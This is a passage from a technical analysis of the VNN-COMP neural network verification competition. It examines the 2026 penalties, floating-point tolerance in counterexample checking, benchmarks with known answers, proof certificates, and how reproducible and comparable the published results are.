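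Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a witness very close to the limit may still change class with the details of execution, and that their rule makes checks reproducible but does not define validity independently of any implementation. Even so, the checks are not perfectly reproducible, because the organisers ran ONNX Runtime on whichever machine each team had chosen. Two teams could submit the same witness and have it checked on different processors, where ONNX Runtime can use different instructions, which may change the last digits.

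### Penalties in 2026

The organisers penalised 1,135 answers in the regular track. Their table combines wrong answers with missing counterexamples, so a penalty can mean that a tool falsely answered unsat, submitted an invalid counterexample or submitted none.

| Tool | Penalties | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 in safeNLP, 89 in CORA's benchmark, 46 in ACAS Xu, 42 in SAT ReLU, 117 in others |
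| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in safeNLP, 8 in SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in safeNLP, 2 in MalBeWare, 1 each in ACAS Xu and cersyve |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 in Dist Shift, 3 in ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had no penalties.

Agate's developer, David Shriver, blames a last-minute bug in the code that processed counterexamples before Agate wrote them out. The results support this explanation. Agate had no sat answers accepted in the regular track. On Collins RUL CNN, Dist Shift, TLL Verify Bench, cersyve and LinearizeNN, it received exactly as many penalties as other tools had confirmed counterexamples, and on safeNLP it received 661 penalties for 662 confirmed counterexamples. Agate's search had probably found real counterexamples, which the bug then corrupted.

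The bug probably does not explain every penalty. On ml4acopf, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 instances unsat, so at most 7 could have counterexamples, but Agate received 15 penalties. On cGAN, Agate received 18 penalties, though at most 13 instances could have counterexamples. On NN4Sys, it received one, although α,β-CROWN proved every instance unsat. If α,β-CROWN is right, at least 14 of Agate's sat answers were wrong for some other reason.

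Ladner and colleagues do not explain why NeuralSAT and nnenum were penalised. Nearly all of the penalties come from safeNLP, a benchmark for networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. Several versions of a sentence are each turned into a list of 30 numbers, and the smallest box is drawn around them. The verifier then checks whether the network classifies every point in the box as positive.

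The stricter input check may have caused the penalties. Both tools use linear programming, a method for finding the best point in a region with flat sides. Such solvers return points on the edge of the region and usually tolerate tiny violations of its bounds. A witness outside the box by a millionth could have passed under the old tolerance but fails in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same commit, or code version, for NeuralSAT, which offers some support for this explanation. The team either entered software written before the change or forgot to update the description. However, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright can also use a linear programming solver and had no penalties on safeNLP, so they may move their witnesses back inside the box. False unsat answers could also explain the penalties.

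Whatever their cause, the 86 penalties moved NeuralSAT from third place to fourth. It solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances, worth about 89 of the benchmark's 100 points, but the penalties reduced its benchmark score to zero. If it had left those 86 instances unanswered, its total would have risen from 1,725.5 to about 1,814.7, just ahead of PyRAT's 1,813.6.

### When nobody finds a counterexample

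Because only another tool's counterexample can refute an unsat answer, a false one goes unnoticed on instances where the search is hard.

SobolBox is a useful test of this safeguard because its developer calls its unsat answers unsound. On cGAN's 21 instances, 10 of its sat answers and 9 of its unsat answers were accepted, and 2 answers were penalised. The two penalised answers were very likely false unsat answers for which other tools found counterexamples, since α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found 12. SobolBox earned full points for its nine accepted unsat answers because nobody found a counterexample, although α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck could each prove only eight. NNV also includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the scoring rules don't distinguish an unsat answer based on it from a proof.

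Unrefuted answers can also lower other tools' scores, since each benchmark awards 100 points to the best tool and scales the rest relative to it. On ViT, ACT gave 77 more unsat answers than α,β-CROWN. Nobody has confirmed these extra answers, but they reduced α,β-CROWN's score from 100 points to 61.5.

### SAT ReLU: networks with known answers

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester designed the SAT ReLU benchmark so that the correct answer to every instance is known in advance. Each answer depends on whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true or false values for its variables. Manino generated 50 formulas that can be made true and 50 that cannot, and encoded each as a network with one hidden layer.

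Manino and colleagues describe how they build such networks for their own benchmark. To get a formula that can be true, they first choose the values and then add random clauses that don't contradict them. To get one that can't, they start with a contradiction, "a and not a", and repeatedly replace a clause with two longer ones. Two replacements turn this contradiction into

(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b)

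which is still false for every choice of a and b.

In the network, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Each clause gets a neuron that is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "a or b" the neuron computes ReLU(1 − a − b). For "a or not b" it computes ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b)), which simplifies to ReLU(b − a). The first output of the network is 1 minus the sum of all these neurons:

y1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

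The formula is true exactly when y1 is at least 1. At a = 0 and b = 0, the first clause is false and y1 = 0. The other three choices of a and b also give y1 = 0.

A verifier, however, may choose any numbers between 0 and 1. At a = b = 0.5 all four neurons are 0 and y1 = 1, so the query would be sat even though the formula can't be true. The network therefore needs a second output that forces each input to be 0 or 1:

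y2 = a − ReLU(2a − 1) + b − ReLU(2b − 1)

The output y2 is 0 only if each input is 0 or 1, and at (0.5, 0.5) it is 1. A counterexample must give y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. No input does both, so the answer is unsat. Manino and colleagues point out that an earlier published construction used a condition that every number between 0 and 1 satisfies, so (0.5, 0.5) would have counted as a counterexample.

These queries lie exactly on a boundary, like "output at least 0.6", but they avoid its rounding problem because all inputs, weights and outputs at a genuine counterexample are small whole numbers, which 32-bit arithmetic represents exactly. The output tolerance is also harmless. If y2 is at most 0.0001, every input is within 0.0001 of 0 or 1, so for an unsatisfiable formula y1 stays close to 0 or below, well short of 1.

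Four tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright) solved all 100 instances in 2026. CORA proved all 50 unsat instances and found 49 of the 50 counterexamples, so its single penalty must be for the remaining sat instance. SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples before computing bounds, had 14 penalties, more than any tool except Agate. The published totals don't show which step failed. NNV and n2v found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the unsat instances, which is a weakness but not an error.

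Passing this test is limited evidence that a tool is sound. The networks have one hidden layer, at most about 35,000 parameters, and no operators beyond matrix multiplication and ReLU, so the test would not reveal a bug in how a tool handles convolutions or softmax.

### SoundnessBench in 2026

SoundnessBench tests larger networks, with convolutions and up to 1.7 million parameters. It uses only operators that most tools support, so that few tools fail merely because they can't read the file. In 2025, all of its instances were sat. The 2026 version has 60 instances, and only some contain planted counterexamples. Five tools each answered unsat on 14 instances without being refuted, which suggests that those 14 are unsat.

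α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and had one answer penalised, on a benchmark that its own team had proposed. Vibecheck found 39, left 7 instances unsolved and had no penalties. PyRAT found 7, also without a penalty. NeuralSAT found 13 and had 8 penalties. Some or all of these may be false unsat answers, but NeuralSAT's trouble with safeNLP makes invalid witnesses a plausible alternative.

The organisers do not yet seem to use the planted counterexamples for scoring. Ladner and colleagues list using known answers as an idea for future competitions. Under the 2026 rules, a tool lost points for a false unsat on SoundnessBench only if a competitor found a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had deliberately made these hard to find. Scoring against the known answers would be an easy improvement, and it would also work for SAT ReLU.

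### Replaying counterexamples in C

Manino and colleagues checked older competition results by a different route. They were building NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 small C programs for testing software verifiers, which are tools that look for errors in ordinary code. A C program fixes details that an ONNX file leaves open, including the order of additions. For f, the boundary query could look like this:

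```
float x0 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
float x1 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
__VERIFIER_assume(x0 >= 0.4f && x0 <= 0.6f);
__VERIFIER_assume(x1 >= 0.0f && x1 <= 0.2f);

float y = fmaxf(x0 - x1, 0.0f) + fmaxf(x1 - x0, 0.0f);
if (y >= 0.6f) reach_error();
```

The first two lines let the inputs take any 32-bit value, and the next two restrict them to the box. The verifier has to decide whether the program can reach the error. In C, "0.6f" is a 32-bit constant and "0.6" is a 64-bit one. As written, the program reaches the error at x0 = 0.600000024. Without the letter f after each constant, that input is outside the box, so the program never reaches the error. The programmer has to choose the precision of each constant in C, whereas each tool made that choice for itself when reading the VNN-LIB 1.0 file.

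Manino and colleagues took six networks and 333 properties from the 2022 competition for two of the nine categories in the collection. They converted the networks to C with the program onnx2c and wrote the properties as conditions like those above. Competing verifiers had found counterexamples for 208 of the properties. Running the C programs on these counterexamples confirmed a violation for 206 properties. For the other two, none of the 11 available counterexamples produced a violation, so Manino and colleagues removed both properties.

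A failure rate of about 1% means that rounding rarely decides the answer, at least on these networks, which have no more than 14 inputs and a few hidden layers. But relying on agreement between tools is still risky. In the two exceptions, one property had five counterexamples and the other had six, presumably from different tools, and all of them failed. They may have been genuine over the real numbers, or they may have passed in 2022 only because of the tolerance.

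The replay could not test the remaining 125 properties, which the competition's verifiers had reported as safe, so Manino and colleagues had to assume those results were correct. They also acknowledge that converting a network to 32-bit C code may introduce a violation that the real-valued version does not have.

Software verifiers could in principle settle these disagreements because they analyse the rounded arithmetic, but they are not ready in practice. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. They could not reliably handle more than one network layer at a time.

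### Proof certificates

To make unsat answers checkable, a verifier would have to output a proof certificate, which records the steps that led to the answer. A small separate program could then check those steps without repeating the search.

For the query "output at least 1.5" on f, with both inputs between 0 and 1, a certificate could list the two cases x0 ≥ x1 and x0 < x1 and the bounds to add in each. In the first case, adding x0 ≤ 1 and −x1 ≤ 0 gives x0 − x1 ≤ 1, which contradicts the query. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover the square and that the additions are right. These checks don't depend on how the verifier found the cases or bounds, so a bug in its search can't make an incorrect certificate pass.

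The organisers' longer-term goal is to require such proofs. If the competition already did, ACT would have needed them for its 77 additional answers on ViT, and SobolBox could not have scored any points for unsat answers. Producing the proofs could take considerable work, because a hard instance may require a very large number of cases, and each team would have to make its tool record all of them in a format the checker can read.

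A certificate also depends on how the checker reads the problem. If the verifier and the checker load the ONNX file with the same code and that code drops a connection, the checker will accept a proof about the wrong network. Even if the network is loaded correctly, a valid certificate for the network r could prove over the real numbers that the output is always above 0.5, while the 32-bit program always returns 0. The certificate would need to specify the arithmetic it assumes, and the checker would need to compare that with the type declared in the query, which VNN-LIB 2.0 makes possible.

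## Public repositories and the rerunning of published results

A published unsat answer usually comes without a certificate to check, but anyone who doubts it can rerun the verifier on the same files. VNN-COMP publishes most of what a rerun requires. There is good evidence that its files let researchers compare a new tool with older ones on the same instances, incomplete evidence that rerunning the same tool gives the same answers, and poor evidence that readers can compare numbers from two papers.

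Outside checks are especially useful because the field is small. Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 competition report were also on teams that entered tools.

### What the competition publishes

Each year's competition has its own GitHub repositories for benchmarks and results. The 2026 results repository contains the scripts that calculate the scores and a csv file for each tool, according to Ladner and colleagues. Their report links to each tool's code and gives the commit for every tool except α,β-CROWN. Teams have had to supply complete installation scripts since 2022, as *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) explains.

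In 2026 the organisers also released the evaluation platform. A research group can install it on its own server, where it runs a tool inside a Docker container, which packages a program with the software it depends on. The organisers did this mainly to save money, since every test run on Amazon's cloud machines uses up their budget. The platform also lets outsiders repeat the competition's procedure without writing their own scripts.

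Repeating the whole competition would still take a long time. The time limits of all 3,618 instances add up to 147.5 hours per tool, so running 13 tools one after another could take up to 1,900 hours, or about 80 days. The actual time would be much lower, because many runs finish early and most teams skip some benchmarks. ACAS Xu alone takes at most six hours per tool.

### One instance, from file to score

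Instance 0 of the ACAS Xu benchmark has a network file, a property file and a time limit of 116 seconds. Instances 0 to 44 are all unsat, so they probably apply the first ACAS Xu property, about slow and distant intruders, to each of the 45 networks in turn.

For each tool, the platform runs the team's script that prepares an instance, then passes the two files and the time limit to a second script that runs the tool. The platform records the answer and running time in the tool's csv file. Ten of the 13 tools returned unsat on instance 0, while n2v, SuperSimple and Agate did not solve it. The table adds each tool's start-up time, which the organisers measured separately on tiny networks.

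| Tool | Listed time (s) | Start-up (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 0.99 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| ACT | 1.36 | 10.9 | 12.3 |
| PyRAT | 2.06 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| α,β-CROWN | 2.37 | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Vibecheck | 3.62 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| CORA | 7.18 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| NeuralSAT | 11.3 | 3.2 | 14.5 |
| Bright | 13.9 | 2.9 | 16.8 |
| SobolBox | 69.1 | 7.4 | 76.5 |
| NNV | 98.3 | 8.2 | 106.5 |

The listed times apparently exclude start-up, because α,β-CROWN's listed time on instance 46 is only 0.33 seconds. Someone who reran ACT and included start-up in the timing would therefore measure about 12 seconds on instance 0 instead of 1.36, and would find ACT slower than CORA rather than faster.

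No tool found a counterexample, so the scoring script gives each of the ten tools 10 points, then adds up each tool's points across the benchmark. α,β-CROWN solved all 186 instances and earned 1,860 points, the highest total, which becomes a benchmark score of 100. CORA solved 184, and its 1,840 points become 98.9.

Readers can trace a penalty in the same way. For example, nnenum received one on ACAS Xu, and the published table of running times shows it was for instance 49, where seven other tools each had a counterexample accepted. A reader could run the listed version of nnenum on that instance to find out what went wrong.

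### Does a rerun give the same answers?

Even a correct rerun can give a different result if the machine is slower. ACT took 99.3 seconds on instance 35. On a machine 20% slower, it would need about 119 seconds and exceed the time limit, so its unsat answer would become a timeout. Docker does not prevent this, because it reproduces the software but not the processor. Tools that search for counterexamples at random points may also find one in some runs and not in others.

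Changes of this kind are harmless as long as no answer switches between sat and unsat. But the processor can also affect whether a counterexample is valid. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that when the organisers replayed some counterexamples on different hardware in 2025, rounding changed the outputs. Some of them violated the property on one machine but not on the other.

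The organisers therefore scored the 2025 runs twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 0.000001. The runs were the same, but the results were not:

| Tool | Penalties, no tolerance | Penalties, small tolerance | Score, no tolerance | Score, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 |
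| CORA | 2 | 20 | 987.2 | 954.6 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 796.4 | 697.3 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 740.3 | 740.8 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 593.3 | 529.0 |

The tolerance made more counterexamples valid. Each valid counterexample refutes other tools' unsat answers, so the penalties increased, and NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking.

The strict count was too lenient towards some unsat answers. Every instance of the 2025 SoundnessBench was sat by design, yet NeuralSAT kept credit for 12 unsat answers on it and CORA for 18. Under the small tolerance, their penalties rose by 12 and 18. Similar errors could go unpenalized under the 2026 rule where the only known counterexample is borderline.

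NeuralSAT's 2025 and 2026 results are close to a rerun, since its team listed the same commit and used the same type of machine in both years. It solved every LinearizeNN and SAT ReLU instance both times. On ACAS Xu it proved 139 instances in each year, but had 47 counterexamples accepted in 2025 and 44 in 2026. On cersyve it proved four instances in 2025 and all six unsat instances in 2026. Its measured start-up time fell from 5.9 to 3.2 seconds.

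If the listed commit is right, something else must have changed, such as the settings, the time limits or the libraries that the installation script downloaded. If it is wrong, the comparison is between two versions of NeuralSAT. On safeNLP, where accepted answers fell from 1,070 to 963 and penalties rose from 0 to 86, the instances and the rule for counterexamples had also changed. This accidental comparison therefore cannot show how repeatable NeuralSAT's results are, but it does show that a commit is useful only if it identifies the code that ran, along with its settings and libraries.

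### Licences and closed source

Many reruns require commercial software that is not free for everyone, such as the optimisation solver Gurobi or the programming environment MATLAB.

| Requirement | Tools in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Gurobi | Bright, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck; α,β-CROWN for some benchmarks |
| Gurobi, optional | ACT, nnenum |
| MATLAB | CORA, NNV |
| closed source, with the developer's own licence | PyRAT |
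| none listed, but full source only on request | Agate |
| none | n2v, SobolBox, SuperSimple |

The seven highest-ranked tools in the regular track all require Gurobi or MATLAB or are closed source. The highest-ranked tool without such a restriction is n2v, in eighth place. The table follows the teams' own descriptions. The summary in the competition report lists no licence for Bright, Vibecheck or nnenum, so someone planning a rerun from the summary alone could miss a restriction.

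These restrictions are often only an inconvenience for university researchers. PyRAT's developers, for instance, offer a free academic licence. Closed source is a bigger problem when a result looks wrong, because an outsider can rerun PyRAT and get the same answer but cannot check its code for a bug.

### Code and settings made for the competition

The α,β-CROWN team keeps a separate repository for each competition and asks people to use it only to reproduce the results, recommending the main version for everything else. Freezing the competition code makes an exact rerun easier, but the published results then come from a version that the team advises against for ordinary use. Agate, Bright, CORA and nnenum also had repositories specific to the 2026 competition.

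These repositories can be hard to follow over time. Of the seven tools in the 2025 results, four had a different link in 2026, and SobolBox had moved from GitHub to Codeberg. Several repositories are in personal accounts, whose owners could delete them. A copy in a permanent archive would be safer.

Settings cause a similar difficulty. NNV's team chooses the solver's approach for each benchmark, starting with exact analysis for some and looser bounds for others. A rerun with the same scripts repeats these choices, but an engineer with a new network has no such script and may get much worse results. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning, and Agate's developers changed only the number of cases it processed at once for large networks. In 2024, 2025 and 2026, the organisers listed less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

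### The same name, different instances

Many benchmarks return every year under the same name, but their files may change. The table gives α,β-CROWN's unsat and sat answers on seven benchmarks for which it solved every instance in both years.

| Benchmark | Instances | 2025 (unsat + sat) | 2026 (unsat + sat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu_2023 | 186 | 139 + 47 | 139 + 47 |
| linearizenn_2024 | 60 | 59 + 1 | 59 + 1 |
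| collins_rul_cnn_2022 | 62 | 39 + 23 | 45 + 17 |
| tllverifybench_2023 | 32 | 15 + 17 | 20 + 12 |
| safenlp_2024 | 1,080 | 433 + 647 | 418 + 662 |
| malbeware | 150 | 131 + 19 | 121 + 29 |
| dist_shift_2023 | 72 | 65 + 7 | 64 + 8 |

Apart from borderline cases, the correct answer to a fixed query cannot change. The last five benchmarks must therefore have contained different queries in the two years, unless α,β-CROWN made mistakes. Mistakes are very unlikely for Collins RUL CNN and TLL Verify Bench, because every other tool that solved all the instances got the same totals that year. Neither the name, including the year in it, nor the number of instances shows the change.

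Matching totals don't prove that the files are identical. SAT ReLU has 50 unsat and 50 sat instances by design, so its totals would stay the same even if the formulas were new every year.

Random seeds probably explain many of the changes. A seed is a number that determines all of a program's "random" choices, so the same seed produces the same files. Collins RUL CNN includes a script with an adjustable seed that picks the points around which to test the network. safeNLP draws its 1,080 queries at random from a larger collection. Both reports list the same commit for TLL Verify Bench, but that commit evidently identifies only the benchmark's code and data, not the 32 instances in the competition.

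Other benchmarks change by design. CIFAR-100 kept only two of the four networks it had in 2022. NN4Sys went from twelve networks to eleven, although it had 194 instances in both years. SoundnessBench gained ten instances and a residual network.

In 2025 the teams could not tune their tools to individual instances, because the instances were new and the teams had to fix their tools' settings before they saw the final test sets. But new instances make it impossible to measure progress from one year to the next. The organisers could solve this by keeping some benchmarks fixed and regenerating others. In each report since 2024 they have proposed scored benchmarks for tracking progress, but they had not introduced them by 2026.

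Changes to a benchmark are harder to notice when it has no description. Seven of the 30 benchmarks in 2026 have no description, including MalBeWare, which also lacked one in 2025. A researcher can still run MalBeWare's 150 instances, but the report does not explain how its authors chose them or why the number of counterexamples rose from 19 to 29. Descriptions that do exist may not match the files. The safeNLP description lists two networks, while the competition's statistics count one.

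### Comparing a new tool on the same instances

The public files work well for comparing new tools with established ones. Six of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition had not appeared in the 2025 results, and the organisers ran all six on the same instances as the established tools. A developer who missed the competition can download the 2026 files and run their own tool on those instances.

Answers are easier to compare than running times, because outside borderline cases the correct answer does not depend on the machine. To compare speed, the developer of a new tool has to rent the same type of machine or rerun the older tools. Most teams in 2026 used Amazon's g5.8xlarge, which has 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and a 24 GB graphics card. The developer has also had time to study the public instances, an advantage the competing teams lacked if the instances were new that year.

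The choice of benchmark also matters. Even SuperSimple, which uses a basic search, solved 149 of MalBeWare's 150 instances, so solving all of them is very weak evidence that a new tool is good. On LSNC-ReLU, by contrast, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances and no other tool solved more than nine.

### Setting two papers' numbers side by side

PyRAT solved 40 NN4Sys instances in 2025 and 163 in 2026. It ran without a graphics card in 2025 and with one in 2026. Its code also changed between the two years, and one network was removed from NN4Sys. The two reports don't contain enough information to determine how much each change contributed to the increase.

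Scores are even less comparable, because each tool's score depends on how the other tools perform. NeuralSAT solved 67 of the 200 vision-transformer instances in 2025 and 63 in 2026, but its score fell from 53.6 to 31.5, mainly because ACT entered and reported solving all 200. Total scores also grow with the number of benchmarks. α,β-CROWN's total rose from 1,566.9 to 2,344.0 as the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, while the tool's average per benchmark stayed at about 98.

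Counts of wrong answers vary just as much. NeuralSAT had 281 in 2024, 5 in 2025 (17 with the small tolerance) and 94 in 2026. The instances and the rules for accepting counterexamples also changed, so these counts don't show whether NeuralSAT became more or less reliable.

### What a paper should cite

"We evaluated our tool on the VNN-COMP benchmarks" does not identify any particular set of problems. A complete reference to the instance traced above would look like this, with the missing values filled in:

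```
Benchmark:  vnncomp2026_benchmarks, commit ...
Instance:   acasxu_2023, number 0, limit 116 s
Property:   VNN-LIB 1.0 file
Network:    ONNX file, opset ...
Tool:       repository, commit ..., settings ...
Machine:    g5.8xlarge
```

The year and commit identify the files. A paper also needs to state the VNN-LIB version because most benchmarks come with files in both versions, which can differ in number type. The ONNX file records the opset, but stating it helps readers notice if someone has converted the network. If a paper reports counterexamples, it should also name the version of ONNX Runtime that checked them and any tolerance used. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, would let readers confirm that they have the same file even if the repository disappears.

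### Studies that reuse the files

Manino and colleagues came closest to independently checking published results when they used C code to replay counterexamples from 2022, but they tested only sat answers and did not rerun the verifiers.

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University made older competition problems harder to verify with a program called ReluSplitter, which rewrites an instance's network without changing the function it computes. The program looks for neurons that are always active or always inactive in the input region, which a verifier can treat as linear, and rewrites the network so that the verifier can no longer treat them that way.

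The network f can illustrate the idea, though ReluSplitter's own construction may differ. On the small box, a = x0 − x1 lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so ReLU(a) is simply a. The following expression has the same value there:

0.4 + ReLU(a − 0.4) − ReLU(0.4 − a)

At a = 0.5 it gives 0.4 + 0.1 − 0 = 0.5, and at a = 0.3 it gives 0.4 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.3. But both neurons now switch between active and inactive inside the box, so a verifier may have to split the problem into cases.

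Li and Nguyen applied ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network without changing the function it computes, to ACAS Xu and three other benchmarks from earlier competitions. The correct answer should stay the same, so a tool that gives opposite answers on the original and rewritten networks very likely has a bug. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the rewritten instances in 2025 and all 120 in a smaller set in 2026.

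Neither study measures how often a rerun reproduces the competition's results. To do that, an independent group would have to install the listed versions, run them on the published files and count how many answers match, how many turn into timeouts and how many switch between sat and unsat. A first test could run n2v, SobolBox and SuperSimple on ACAS Xu, and would need no commercial licences and at most 18 hours of computing time.
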